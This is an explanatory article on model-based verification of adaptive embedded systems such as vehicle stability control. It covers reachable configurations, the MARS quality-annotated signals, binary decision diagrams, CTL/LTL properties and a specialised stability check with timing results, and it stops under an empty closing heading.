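# Verifying every configuration a self-reconfiguring system can reach

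## Configurations, reachable states and what verification must show

A self-reconfiguring system is a computer-controlled system that swaps some of its own algorithms, sensors or components while it runs. Many are embedded systems, which are computers that control a larger machine from inside it. One example is electronic stability control in cars, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. To do this, it needs the yaw rate, the speed at which the car turns about its vertical axis. The legal definition in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires such a system to have a means of determining the yaw rate and a means of monitoring the driver's steering.

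*From Model-Based Design to Formal Verification of Adaptive Embedded Systems* (Adler, Schaefer and colleagues, 2007) describes a stability controller that estimates the yaw rate from the steering angle and the vehicle's speed when the yaw-rate sensor fails. If the tyres roll without sliding, a car with wheelbase L that travels at speed v with its front wheels at an angle δ rotates at about v·tan(δ)/L. This formula is wrong on ice, which is presumably why the controller modelled in *Model-Based Development of an Adaptive Vehicle Stability Control System* (Adler, Schaefer and Schüle, 2008) can use the steering-based estimate only while wheel slip is probably low. The yaw-rate component in that controller has six configurations: one uses the sensor, four use different estimates, and one shuts the component down.

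The simpler response to a dead sensor is to switch stability control off. In *A Failsafe Strategy for a Vehicle Dynamics Control (VDC) System* (2004), a team at the Politecnico di Torino instead proposed a recovery algorithm that replaces the failed signal with an estimate and keeps the control active. One motive for this kind of adaptation is cost. Trapp, Adler and colleagues argue in *Runtime adaptation in safety-critical automotive systems* (2007) that it uses redundancy the car already has, so the manufacturer need not pay for spare channels.

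The saving brings a new kind of design error. An estimate is usually worse than a measurement, so the components that use the yaw rate may have to change their own algorithms too, and then so may the components that depend on those. In an example from Fraunhofer's *The Story of Resilience, Part 4* (2023), a sensor loses its calibration when the car drives into a cold, foggy valley, which sets off such a chain of changes. *Verifying the Adaptation Behavior of Embedded Systems* (Schneider, Schuele and Trapp, 2006) reports that in real systems it is not unusual for one sensor fault to affect more than 80% of the services.

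Testing can only sample these chains. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* that testing and simulation alone cannot ensure that autonomous robots behave correctly, and the same concern applies to a car that rearranges its own software. The alternative is model-based verification, in which engineers write a mathematical model of the system and try to prove, before deployment, that every configuration it can reach and every change between configurations is acceptable.

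### States, transitions and reachable sets

A module is one functional part of a system, such as the component that supplies the yaw rate. A configuration is either one of the behavioural variants a module can run or the combination of variants active across the whole system. The nominal configurations are all possible combinations of one variant per module, whether or not they can occur in the running system.

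A state describes the system more fully than a configuration does. In the model that Adler and colleagues set out in 2007, a state assigns a value to every variable in the system: the inputs, the outputs, whatever the modules store internally, and the information about signal quality that modules use to choose their configurations. A transition takes the system from one state to the next in one cycle. In each cycle, a module reads the system's current inputs but reads other modules' outputs from the previous cycle. All modules then choose their configurations and compute their outputs simultaneously. The worked example below depends on the one-cycle delay.

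The remaining definitions are standard and appear in *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on verifying hardware designs. A state s′ is a successor of a state s if some input takes the system from s to s′ in one transition. The reachable set contains the initial states, their successors, the successors of those, and so on. An invariant is a property that holds in every reachable state. For example, "the controller is never off while all its sensors work" is an invariant if no permitted sequence of inputs can make it false.

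The reachable set may be too large or too irregular to write down. An over-approximation can then stand in for it: a simpler set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly some states that the system never enters. If Reach is the reachable set, Over the larger set and Bad the set of unacceptable states, the reasoning is

Reach ⊆ Over and Over ∩ Bad = ∅, therefore Reach ∩ Bad = ∅.

If the larger set contains a bad state, the system may still be safe, because that state may be unreachable. To settle the question, someone must find either a tighter set with no bad states or a real path to a bad state.

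### How fast the configurations multiply

If each of n modules has k configurations, the system has kⁿ nominal configurations. Ten modules with three variants each give 59,049 combinations, and thirty give about 206 trillion. Some of these may be unreachable, but Adler and colleagues point out that in the worst case the number of configurations a system can adapt to grows exponentially with the number of modules.

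The 28 components of the 2008 vehicle stability controller have 70 configurations in total. Spread as evenly as possible, with two or three per component, these would yield 2¹⁴ × 3¹⁴ combinations, or about 78 billion. The true number is lower because the yaw-rate component alone has six configurations, and an uneven spread makes the product smaller. There are far more states than combinations, because a state also includes the value of every signal. Adler, Schaefer and Schüle count roughly 5 × 10¹⁸ reachable states.

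Verification researchers call this growth the state explosion problem. Each additional on/off variable doubles the number of conceivable states, and a tool that stores states one by one soon runs out of memory, as *Handling state space explosion in verification of component-based systems* (2017) explains. Visiting every state can also take too long. Adler and colleagues' running example in the 2007 paper, a building automation model with four modules, has about 1.5 × 10²⁰ reachable states. A computer that visited a billion of them every second would need more than 4,000 years. Practical tools avoid this by handling large sets of states at once, but Su and colleagues note that no participating tool could solve 46 of the cases in the 2025 hardware model checking competition.

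### A building small enough to search by hand

A cut-down version of the building example fits on a page. It has three modules.

- Occupancy detection works out whether anyone is in the room. It runs in configuration camera if the camera works, in motion if the camera has failed but the motion detector works, and in off if both have failed.
- Light control runs in dim, switch or off. If occupancy detection was off in the previous cycle, the lights are off. Otherwise light control chooses dim if the dimmer works and switch if it does not.
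- The alarm is full if occupancy detection was in camera in the previous cycle, and reduced in every other case.

The camera, the motion detector and the dimmer may each fail or recover at any cycle. Occupancy detection responds to its sensors in the same cycle, while the other two modules respond one cycle later because they read its previous value. The system starts with occupancy detection off, the lights off and the alarm reduced. The modules' configurations form 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 nominal combinations. Only the configurations carry over from one cycle to the next, so a combination of them can serve as the state.

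The search begins with the single starting combination. In the next cycle, the sensors may put occupancy detection in any of its three configurations, but the lights must stay off and the alarm must stay reduced because both respond to an occupancy value of off. The search has now found three combinations, including the starting one.

From these three combinations, one more cycle can lead to 6 + 6 + 3 = 15. If occupancy detection was in its camera configuration, the alarm becomes full, the lights become dim or switch depending on the dimmer, and occupancy detection may move to any of its three configurations, which makes six combinations. If it was in motion, there are six more, with the alarm reduced instead of full. If it was off, the cycle leads to the same three combinations as before.

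A further cycle adds nothing to the reachable set, because the possible outcomes of a cycle depend only on the previous occupancy value, the sensors and the dimmer, and the search has already tried all three occupancy values with every possible input. The reachable set is therefore complete, with exactly 15 members. The table shows all 18 nominal combinations.

| Lights and alarm | Occupancy: camera | Occupancy: motion | Occupancy: off |
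|---|---|---|---|
| Off, reduced | transient | transient | settled (start) |
| Dim, full | settled | transient, fault | transient, fault |
| Switch, full | settled | transient, fault | transient, fault |
| Dim, reduced | transient | settled | transient |
| Switch, reduced | transient | settled | transient |
| Off, full | unreachable | unreachable | unreachable |

The bottom row illustrates the invariant that the alarm is never full while the lights are off. A full alarm requires that occupancy detection was in camera mode one cycle earlier, whereas the lights are off only if detection was off in that cycle. An engineer who used all 18 nominal combinations as an over-approximation could not confirm the invariant, because three of them violate it and the list does not show that those three are impossible.

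### Faults that exist only during a change

A settled configuration persists as long as the inputs stay constant, whereas a transient one appears only while a change propagates through the system. Only 5 of the 15 reachable combinations are settled. With a working camera, the alarm is full and the lights are in dim or switch. With motion detection alone, the alarm is reduced and the lights are in dim or switch. With neither sensor, the alarm is reduced and the lights are off. Each of the five is sensible, so an inspector checking them individually would pass them all.

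Suppose the building's owner requires that the alarm never run in its full configuration without a working camera. Four reachable combinations, marked as faults in the table, break this rule, and all four are transient. For example, when the camera fails in a room where everything had been working, occupancy detection switches to motion in the same cycle, but the alarm still reads the old value, camera, and stays in its full configuration. One cycle later it reads motion and drops to reduced, so it has run in full for one cycle without a working camera.

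Engineers have to judge whether a delay of one cycle matters, because the search cannot determine this. The delay is a defect if one missing image is enough to start a siren. In the model, the fault never lasts for two cycles in a row, because a failed camera in one cycle forces a reduced alarm in the next. But if a loose cable makes the camera fail and recover in alternate cycles, the fault returns every second cycle for as long as the cable stays loose.

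Adler and colleagues write that considering each configuration separately is not sufficient and that one has to check the adaptation process as a whole. They soon had a practical example in the first design of the vehicle stability controller, where the yaw-rate component had a configuration that estimated the yaw rate from the front wheels. Model checking, which automatically explores a system model to decide whether a property holds in all its possible runs, revealed that this configuration never stayed active for more than one cycle. Interactions with other components always made the yaw-rate component switch to the steering-based estimate. The configuration was reasonable on its own, and the system could reach it, but it could never serve its purpose. Adler, Schaefer and Schüle grant that this flaw might not have endangered anyone.

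### What there is to prove

Engineers want to know more than whether a system can reach a bad state. Schneider and colleagues list questions that often come up with adaptive systems. Can the system reach a given configuration, and can it always leave it? Can it return there infinitely often? Do the configurations of different components depend on one another? How long does an adaptation take, and does it ever end?

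The last property to verify is stability, which means that adaptations stop after finitely many steps once the inputs stop changing. The small building is stable because, after the last change in the inputs, occupancy detection is right immediately and the other modules are right one cycle later. It would become unstable if a designer made a small, plausible change and let the full alarm take over the camera for recording, so that occupancy detection fell back on motion whenever the alarm had been full one cycle earlier. If every sensor was working, occupancy detection was using the camera and the alarm was reduced, the alarm would become full. Occupancy detection would then switch to motion, the alarm would be reduced again, and occupancy detection would return to the camera. The system would repeat this four-cycle loop forever, even though each module followed its own rules correctly.

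A proof of stability has to consider the order in which states follow one another, because each state in such a loop may be harmless and a list of reachable states would not reveal the loop. An invariant is a claim about each state individually, so checking every reachable state is enough to prove or disprove it.

A proof of either kind applies only to the model. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) states that the guarantee covers all possible executions provided that the actual execution respects the model. In the model of the small building, the camera either works or has failed, and the system can always detect which. The model doesn't include a camera that freezes on its last image while reporting that it works, so checking the 15 combinations doesn't cover that fault.

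The hand search was bound to end because there were only 18 combinations to find. Systems with unbounded counters or unlimited memory have no such limit, and many verification questions about them are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly, in finite time, for every possible case. The classic example, from Alan Turing's work in 1936, is whether a given program will ever halt. If some program could always tell, one could write a second program that used it to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong. Whether a program halts is a question about reachability, because it depends on whether the program ever gets to its final step, so no general method can settle reachability for all programs either. A person or a tool may still prove that a particular infinite system is safe, but no tool can always finish with the right answer. Schneider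 and colleagues therefore warn that their own model checking algorithms may not terminate for infinite-state systems.

All the systems described so far choose among variants that engineers wrote in advance. AI systems built on language models, which are neural networks that generate text, can change after deployment without such a list. Their behaviour can change with the context, the text the model has received and produced so far, while the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. It can also change through persistent memory, information that the system stores outside its weights and reads back in later sessions. Online fine-tuning changes the weights themselves by continuing the training after deployment.

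## Modelling adaptation separately from function

A stability controller computes numbers, such as a yaw rate or a brake force, and decides which algorithm computes them. The faults in the small building, such as the full alarm without a camera and the loop that never ended, all arose from such decisions. An engineer can therefore answer many questions with a model that keeps the decisions and drops the numbers, and this model is much faster to analyse. For their building example, Adler and colleagues needed 92 seconds to construct the transitions for properties that involve function, and about one second for those that involve adaptation alone.

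They built that example with the modelling method MARS (Methodologies and Architectures for Runtime Adaptive Systems). *Modeling the adaptation behavior of adaptive embedded systems* (Trapp, 2005) set out its central idea of attaching a description of quality to the data that components exchange. Each component's interface then provides all the information the component needs to adapt, so nobody has to trace dependencies across the whole system by hand. Bosch applied the approach in developing its electronic stability program.

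### Signals that carry their own quality

A signal in MARS has a value and a quality. In the building, the occupancy signal might have the value "someone is here" and the quality "derived from motion". Adler and colleagues call a data type that covers both parts a dative. The quality consists of the method that produced the value, which they call the mode, and attributes that suit that mode. They decided against one general measure of quality, such as relative error, because it makes little sense for a yes-or-no signal.

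In Schneider and colleagues' published version, the motion mode has a reaction point attribute that runs from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.5. At 0 the detector responds to movements of the body, at 1 to movements of the arms and legs, and at 2 even to facial expressions.

An engineer designing the light control can work out from this how the signal might be wrong. Someone who sits reading may not move for several minutes, so the lights should stay on for a while after the last movement, and longer if the detector is coarse. The engineer doesn't need to know why the signal is in motion mode, or even that the building has a camera.

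### From a failed camera to the lights

Each configuration of a module has four parts. The first is the behaviour, meaning the algorithm itself. The guard is a condition on the qualities of the signals the module requires, and the configuration can run only if its guard is true. A priority settles which configuration runs when several guards are true. Influence rules then set the quality of the signals that the module provides to others. Schneider and colleagues give these rules for occupancy detection:

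| Priority | Configuration | Guard | Quality of the occupancy signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Camera | Camera image available | Full occupancy detection |
| 3 | Transponder | Transponder signal available | Transponder |
| 2 | Motion | Motion signal available, reaction point above 0 | Full occupancy detection if the reaction point is above 1, otherwise motion |
| 1 | Off | Always true | Unavailable |

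In their example the camera fails and motion detection replaces it. By these rules a working transponder would take over first, so suppose that no transponder signal is available and that the motion detector has a reaction point of 1. In the cycle in which the camera fails, occupancy detection does the following:

1. It reads the qualities of its inputs. The camera image and the transponder signal are unavailable, while the motion signal is available with a reaction point of 1.
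2. It evaluates the guards. Those of motion and off are true, and motion has the higher priority.
3. It runs the motion algorithm to work out whether anyone is in the room.
4. It goes through the influence rules in order and applies the first one whose condition holds. A reaction point of 1 is not above 1, so the occupancy signal gets the mode motion, with the reaction point attached.

Light control reads the new quality one cycle later. It keeps its configuration but raises a parameter called tOff from 0 to 5, which delays switching the lights off when the room seems empty. Parameters let a module adapt more finely than a change of configuration would. Schneider and colleagues also suggest a parameter for motion detection. With a reaction point r, the module would treat the room as empty after 600 × (2 − r)/2 units of time without motion, which is 300 units for the detector in this example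 and 0 for one that can register a facial expression.

The car's yaw-rate component uses the same scheme with more demanding guards. In the 2008 model by Adler and colleagues, the steering-based estimate needs the steering angle and a speed derived from the wheels with a low probability of slip. The front-wheel estimate needs the steering angle and both front-wheel speeds, while the rear-wheel estimate needs only the two rear-wheel speeds. If the yaw-rate sensor has already failed, losing the steering angle rules out the first two estimates, and the component falls back on the rear-wheel estimate.

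### Quality that flows against the data

In the camera example, quality travelled in the same direction as the data, from the sensor towards the lights. With an actuator, it has to travel in the opposite direction. Light control sends a brightness value to the lamp, but only the lamp module can detect whether the dimmer works, and light control needs this information to choose a sensible algorithm.

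MARS gives each connection point of a module two labels, one marking it as an input or output for data and the other as required or provided for quality. For example, the brightness signal is an output of light control because the value leaves there, but light control requires the signal's quality, which the lamp provides.

When the dimmer fails, the lamp module switches to a configuration that can only turn the light on and off, and it sets the quality of its signal to match. One cycle later, light control reads this quality, stops adjusting the brightness, and changes to a simple routine that switches the light according to how bright the room is and whether anyone is there. During that cycle, light control may still send a brightness level that the lamp can't produce.

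Backward flow makes circular dependencies easier to create, because a module's output can affect its own choice of configuration. If this happened within a single instant, the choice would depend on itself. Schneider and colleagues translate their models into Quartz, a programming language whose compiler checks for such dependencies. The one-cycle delay between modules prevents instantaneous circular dependencies between them, but slower ones remain possible, such as the endless alternation between camera and motion in the small building.

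A chain of adaptations can also be long without forming a cycle. Schneider and colleagues cite Trapp's thesis for their figure of more than 80% of services affected by one sensor fault. A year later, Schüle (2007) wrote "up to 80%" in *Verification of Adaptive Embedded Systems*, which turns a figure that real systems often exceed into a maximum. Neither publication names the systems or defines an affected service, and the percentage depends on whether a module counts when it only lengthens a delay, as light control did above. The figure is better read as a report of engineering experience than as a measured rate.

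### The module as a mathematical object

To prove anything about these chains, one needs a precise definition of the system. Schaefer and Poetzsch-Heffter (2006), in *Using Abstraction in Modular Verification of Synchronous Adaptive Systems*, supplied one, and Adler and colleagues translate MARS models into a slightly revised version of it. "Synchronous" means that all modules take their steps together, cycle by cycle. A module m is a tuple, or ordered list, of six parts:

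m = (in, out, loc, init, confs, adaptation)

Here *in*, *out* and *loc* are the sets of input, output and local variables for ordinary data, and *init* gives the local variables their starting values. The set *confs* contains the configurations, and each of these is a triple:

(guardⱼ, next_stateⱼ, next_outⱼ)

The guard determines when configuration j may run. The other two parts are functions that compute the module's new local values and outputs from its current inputs and previous local values. The number j replaces the priority, but in reverse order, so the module runs the lowest-numbered configuration whose guard is true. Designers should include a default configuration, off, for when no other guard is true.

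The last part, *adaptation*, is a second small machine on top of the first:

adaptation = (adapt_in, adapt_out, adapt_loc, adapt_init, adapt_next_state, adapt_next_out)

The adaptation part of a module has its own inputs, outputs, local variables and starting values, which hold qualities and other information about adaptation instead of data. One of its two functions updates the local variables. The other, *adapt_next_out*, computes the qualities that the module provides, so it contains the influence rules. In the building example, the motion signal becomes two variables, the detected motion in the set *in* and its quality in the set *adapt_in*.

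In the formal model, a system consists of a set of modules, its external inputs and outputs, and two separate wiring plans, one for data and one for adaptation. The model can therefore represent the failed dimmer, where the data connection runs from light control to the lamp and the adaptation connection runs from the lamp back to light control.

Schaefer and Poetzsch-Heffter let guards depend on ordinary data as well as adaptation variables, whereas Adler and colleagues define them over adaptation variables alone. This restriction is very useful because one can delete all the data and algorithms and the remaining model still determines which configuration is active in every cycle. An engineer who wants a module to switch because of a data value must first turn that value into a quality. The car model does this with wheel slip, which appears in the guards only as a low, medium or high probability.

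The local adaptation variables give a module memory, which MARS did not use in 2007. Schaefer and Poetzsch-Heffter illustrate its use with a module that chooses between two sensors, each with a confidence score. Sensor 1 is usually better but sometimes produces very bad readings. The module switches to sensor 2 when sensor 1's confidence has been below 50 for more than two cycles in a row, and switches back only after it has been above 100 for three cycles in a row. Two counters track these cycles, so a single good or bad reading isn't enough to make the module switch.

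### What the model takes for granted

All of this requires engineers to write down every configuration in advance. Schaefer and Poetzsch-Heffter impose this limit deliberately, because it makes the system predictable. If someone later installs a fifth way of detecting occupancy, based on the sound of voices, the existing proofs won't cover it. The other modules will also have no rules for a signal in voice mode, so light control might match only the guard for off and leave people in the dark. In *Safety in Open Systems*, Daniel Schneider complains more broadly that established safety methods rely on systems and contexts being completely known, which he thinks engineers can no longer assume.

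A finite set of configurations can still be too large for anyone to inspect. In *A model-based approach for exploring the space of adaptation behaviors*, Adler (2013) puts the number of possible configurations of the electronic stability program at more than 10⁷² and proposes a systematic way to select at design time which ones to implement.

The model also needs explicit switching rules. Some adaptive systems use machine learning to estimate how well each option would perform, then choose based on those estimates. *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi, 2022) studies what happens when conditions change and the options no longer perform as they did. It adds another layer of learning that detects new situations and updates the estimates. This may well improve the system's choices, but it leaves no fixed guard to copy into a model, and a rule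 that engineers extract and verify one month may be out of date the next.

A cautious engineer could model the learned component as able to choose any configuration at any time, which over-approximates what it might do. In the small building, the proof that the alarm is never full while the lights are off would still hold, because it doesn't depend on how occupancy detection chooses its configuration. Other guarantees would be lost. Occupancy detection could stay in its camera configuration long after the camera failed, so the full alarm could run without a camera indefinitely instead of for one cycle. The module could also switch back and forth forever, so stability would no longer be guaranteed.

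Finally, the proof holds only if its assumptions about the qualities are true. Schaefer and Poetzsch-Heffter prove that the confidence of their system's output never stays low for three cycles in a row, but they assume that the confidence of sensor 2, and of a third sensor further along, never falls below 50. Without that assumption, the switching rule itself can prolong a bad output. If sensor 2's confidence dropped to 20 while sensor 1's recovered to 80, the module would stay with sensor 2, because it switches to sensor 1 only when that sensor's confidence exceeds 100. The output could then remain bad for as long as the sensors stayed that way.

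A wrong quality is worse than a low one, because the modules that receive it do not adapt. *In-flight upset* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2011) describes a case from aviation, where data carry a status label much like a MARS quality. On an Airbus A330, the label can mark a value as normal, unreliable because of a failure, impossible to compute, or part of a test. On 7 October 2008, one of the three units that supply air and motion data on Qantas flight 72 began to send false values. It correctly marked its motion data as invalid, but it marked wrong readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, as valid. The flight computers twice pitched the aircraft nose-down, injuring at least 110 passengers and nine crew members. The unit's manufacturer had not identified this type of failure in its safety analysis.

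The A330's flight computers compared the readings from all three units. If either of the two units they mainly relied on deviated from the others, the computers used a previously stored value for 1.2 seconds. According to the ATSB, this worked very well in general but could not handle several false spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm.

Schaefer and Poetzsch-Heffter suggest a similar safeguard for their sensors, a monitor that lowers the confidence assigned to a sensor when its reading changes a lot in a short time. Such a monitor would catch many spikes, but it would still rate a frozen sensor as reliable because the reading never changes.

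## Searching the reachable configurations by model checking

The hand search of the small building ended when another cycle added no new combinations. A model checker follows the same procedure with sets of states. Let I be the set of initial states, and let Succ(Q) contain every successor of every state in a set Q. The tool computes

R₀ = I, Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ ∪ Succ(Rᵢ)

and stops when a round leaves the set unchanged. In the small building, the sets have 1, 3, 15 and again 15 members. The result is a least fixed point, which here means the smallest set that contains the initial states and all successors of its own members.

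In a finite system the computation must end because the sets only grow, and the difficulty lies in storing them. The number of rounds depends on how many cycles the system needs to reach its most remote state, which can be few even if the system is huge. A hundred independent switches that may all flip in the same cycle have 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, but the search needs only one round to reach them all and another to confirm that none is missing.

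### Storing a set without listing its members

A tool can store a condition that is true of exactly the states in a set instead of listing the states. For the small building's reachable set, the condition can be as short as "the lights are on or the alarm is reduced", which is true of all 15 reachable combinations and none of the three unreachable ones. It doesn't mention occupancy detection, so it would stay the same length even if that module had fifty configurations.

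Tools commonly store such conditions as binary decision diagrams, in the form that Bryant developed in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (1986). A diagram is like a flowchart in which each node tests one yes/no variable and has one outgoing arrow for each answer. Every path ends at 1 (the state belongs to the set) or 0 (it does not). *Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) uses the condition (a and b) or (c and d) as an example. If a, c and d are true and b is false, the path goes from a to b, then to c because b is false, then to d, and ends at 1. Seven of the 16 possible assignments satisfy the condition, but the diagram needs only four nodes.

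Bryant requires the variables to appear in the same order on every path. He then removes any node whose two arrows lead to the same node and merges identical parts of the diagram. For a given order, each set has exactly one diagram in this reduced form. The tool therefore only has to compare the new diagram with the old one to find out whether a round of the search has added anything.

The tool also represents the transitions as a diagram, T(s, s′), which is true if s′ is a successor of s. To compute the successors of a set Q, the tool joins the diagrams for Q(s) and T(s, s′) with a logical "and". It then eliminates the old variables one at a time, by setting each to false, then to true, and joining the two results with "or". Finally, it renames the new variables as the old ones. These steps move the whole set forward one cycle without looking at any individual state. Combining two diagrams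 takes time at most proportional to the product of their sizes, so the search is fast as long as the diagrams stay small.

Decision diagrams can often represent large sets of states compactly, because large systems tend to have a regular structure. Burch and colleagues verified models with more than 10²⁰ states when, by their account, methods that listed states one by one could handle at most 10⁸. They also warn that decision diagrams do not always prevent a state explosion.

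The size of the diagram depends heavily on the order of the variables. In a version of the example with 20 pairs, the condition is true if both members of any pair are true. The diagram has 40 nodes if partners are next to each other in the order, but more than two million if all the first members come before all the second members, because each path then has to record which first members were true. Finding the best order is computationally hard, but in Bryant's experience a person who understands the system can usually choose a good one.

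Bryant proves that diagrams for integer multiplication grow exponentially with the number of digits, whatever the variable order. This is another reason to leave numerical values out of a model of adaptation. A brake controller multiplies speeds and angles, but the guards that select its configurations mostly compare quality labels.

### Four questions to ask of every module

Engineers use a temporal logic, a notation for claims about what happens over time, to state the properties they want to check. In computation tree logic (CTL), each claim about time begins with A, for all paths, or E, for at least one path. A path is one possible run of the system. G means "always", F means "at some point", and X means "in the next cycle". AG p therefore means that p is an invariant, and EF p means that the system can reach a state where p is true.

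Adler and colleagues checked the car with four formulas that make sense for almost any adaptive system. In each formula, c is a module's current configuration, and i ranges over all of that module's configurations.

| Property | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness | AG(c = off → EF c ≠ off) | A module that is off can always come back on |
| Reachability | AG(⋀ᵢ EF c = configᵢ) | Whatever has happened so far, every configuration is still within reach |
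| Safety | AG(⋁ᵢ c = configᵢ) | The module is always in one of its defined configurations |
| Persistence | ⋀ᵢ EF EG c = configᵢ | Every configuration can, under some inputs, stay active indefinitely |

The checker also evaluates these formulas by computing fixed points. For EF p, it starts with the states where p is true and repeatedly adds their predecessors. For EG p, it starts with the same states and repeatedly deletes any that has no successor left in the set. The remaining states are those from which p can stay true forever.

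The reachability property implies liveness for any module that has a configuration besides off, so checking liveness separately is mainly useful when the reachability property fails. Whether either property holds depends on how the model treats faults. If a broken camera stayed broken forever, the camera configuration would be unreachable after the first failure, and the reachability property would be false even for a sensible design. Both properties concern only what can happen, so a module that came back on only after an extremely unlikely series of inputs would satisfy them.

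Of the four properties, only persistence distinguishes configurations that can settle from those that are always transient. Checking persistence exposed the car's short-lived front-wheel estimate.

The small building satisfies all four properties, but it has four reachable combinations in which the alarm runs in full without a working camera. To find these, the engineer has to write the owner's rule as a property of this application: AG(alarm = full → camera works). The model checker then reports a violation and can produce a trace, a run that leads to it. The shortest trace here has three states. The building starts with everything off, occupancy detection switches to the camera, and the camera fails one cycle later, just as the alarm becomes full. Schneider and colleagues note that, because Quartz programs are deterministic, engineers can replay such a trace in a simulator to look for the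 bug.

Adler and colleagues wrote rules of this kind to protect the car's basic functions. One requires that the component limiting the steering angle never be off while the driver's steering signal is available and the steering motor works. Another requires the same of the component correcting the yaw rate, provided that the brake actuators work.

### Checking that adaptation comes to an end

The four formulas do not check stability. Persistence would fail in the altered building, where the alarm takes over the camera, because the camera configuration can never last more than two cycles. But if the alarm took over the camera only while the dimmer was broken, every configuration could persist under some inputs, and the endless loop would still occur under others.

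In a conference talk, Adler and colleagues illustrated the danger with two car components, one that calculates yaw rate and one that calculates speed. Each can use either the wheel speeds or the other component's output, and the two keep switching methods even though the inputs stay the same.

Stability is a claim about what happens along a single run, so Adler and colleagues express it in linear temporal logic (LTL):

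AG(G φ_in → FG φ_so)

φ_in is true in a cycle if the inputs stay the same in the next cycle, and φ_so is true if the internal variables and outputs do. The formula means that at every point of every run, if the inputs never change again, the internal variables and outputs eventually stop changing for good. CTL has no equivalent formula because it requires a path quantifier before every temporal operator, whereas stability relates the inputs and the configurations along the same path.

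Standard tools can check the LTL formula, but at a high price. Once the inputs are constant, the remaining task is to show that every path settles, which becomes

μy. □(νx. ((y ∨ φ_so) ∧ □x))

The symbol □ means "in all successors", μ marks a least fixed point, and ν marks a greatest fixed point, which the tool computes by starting with all states and removing some. The outer computation collects states from which the system is bound to settle. The inner computation uses y, the set collected so far, so the tool must rerun it whenever y grows. If the outer computation takes m rounds and the inner one takes up to n, the total can approach m × n inner rounds.

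Adler and colleagues avoid the nesting by changing the system before they search it. Their check has four steps:

1. Remove every transition that changes an input, and every transition from a state to itself. This leaves T′ = {(s, s′) ∈ T : s ≠ s′ and s, s′ have the same inputs}.
2. Find the states from which an endless path remains in T′. To do this, start with all states and repeatedly delete those that have no successor left.
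3. Compute the reachable set with the original transitions T, so that the inputs may change freely.
4. Compare the two sets. The system is stable if and only if they have no state in common.

To prove the theorem, suppose that the inputs stay constant forever on some run but the system never settles. The run must then change state infinitely often, and the cycles that change the state form an endless path in T′. Conversely, every step along an endless path in T′ changes the state but not the inputs, so it must change an internal variable or an output. A system that follows this path therefore never settles.

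The small building shows how the deletion works. For each setting of its camera, motion detector and dimmer, there are 18 combinations of configurations. The first round deletes the one combination that is settled under those inputs. The second deletes the five that lead to it in one cycle, and the third deletes the other twelve. Nothing remains, so the building is stable. In the altered version with all devices working, no combination is settled, because each of the 18 leads to a different one. The first round therefore deletes nothing, and since the building can reach some of these states, it is unstable.

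The third step is necessary because an endless loop does no harm if the system can never enter it. Adler and colleagues give an example with five states, two of which alternate forever. No path leads from the initial state to these two, so the system is stable.

Steps 2 and 3 don't depend on each other's results, so their rounds add up to m + n instead of multiplying. The forward search can also stop early if the system is unstable, because one reachable state with an endless path is enough to prove instability.

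### How long the checks took

Schneider and colleagues made the first measurement in 2006. They modelled a building with an alarm, light control and occupancy detection, each with up to five configurations, and checked 23 properties in less than two seconds. The later studies used the larger building model and the car.

| | Building (2007) | Car (2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Modules | 4 | 28 |
| Reachable states | about 1.5 × 10²⁰ | about 5 × 10¹⁸ |
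| Generic properties | under 1 second each | 151 in 782 or 298 seconds |
| Stability, standard LTL check | 130 seconds, 39 iterations | more than 1 hour |
| Stability, specialised check | under 1 second, 9 iterations | 1,723 seconds |

The building model has 108 variables. Besides the generic properties, Adler and colleagues checked five that involve the building's function. One is that the light will be on in the next cycle if it is available and the requested brightness is above zero. Each of these checks also took only a few seconds, not counting the 92 seconds the tool needed to construct the transitions.

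The specialised stability check was more than 130 times as fast as the standard one on the building. It needed about a quarter as many iterations, and its average iteration took at most about a tenth of a second, compared with more than three seconds in the standard check. Avoiding the nested computation therefore explains only part of the speedup. The rest presumably came from smaller diagrams, since the specialised check works with simpler sets.

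Schüle presented the car in September 2007 as a traction control system. The vehicle stability controller that Adler and colleagues described six months later has the same numbers of modules, configurations and properties, so it is evidently the same system. The system ran on a one-fifth-scale remote-controlled car. Its software limits the steering angle at high speed, reduces the throttle when the rear wheels slip, and uses the brakes to correct the yaw rate.

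Schüle's two totals for the 151 properties come from two ways of writing the same model. The slower version took 782 seconds and the one with event variables took 298, a factor of 2.6, although the car behaves the same in both. In Quartz, an event variable lasts only for the cycle in which the program sets it, while an ordinary variable keeps its value until something changes it and so adds to the state the model checker has to track from one cycle to the next.

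In the 2008 paper, the total checking time is only 168 seconds, on a 2.8 GHz Pentium 4 with 512 MB of memory. The paper does not explain the improvement. Two of the 151 formulas account for almost three-quarters of that time: the slowest liveness check took 71.5 seconds and the slowest reachability check 52.1, while the averages were about three seconds or less. An engineer who tried the method on a few typical modules could therefore badly underestimate how long the whole system would take to check.

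The 2008 figures also confirm that the car's 70 configurations are the total for all modules together. Each configuration has its own persistence formula, and 758 iterations at an average of 10.8 per formula make 70 formulas. Even at the upper limit of 6¹⁴ combinations, each combination has on average at least 64 million reachable states, which differ only in their inputs, qualities and other variables. A search through the combinations alone would miss nearly all of these differences.

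The number of reachable states is a poor predictor of how long a check takes. The building has about 30 times as many reachable states as the car, but its stability check took less than a second, while the car's took almost half an hour. The time depends on how compactly the diagrams can represent the sets of states and how many rounds the search needs, and both depend on how the modules interact.

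The car's stability check was also much slower than its generic checks. Adler and colleagues explain that each generic property concerns one module, so the tool can first drop the parts of the model that don't affect it. Stability involves the complete system. The specialised method's speed-up is harder to judge for the car than for the building, because the standard check had not finished after an hour. It is at least a factor of two and could be far larger.

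The paper reports how long the stability checks took for both systems but not their outcome. Both systems presumably passed, since the paper describes the faults that the other checks revealed and mentions no endless loop.

### Sensors, timing and code

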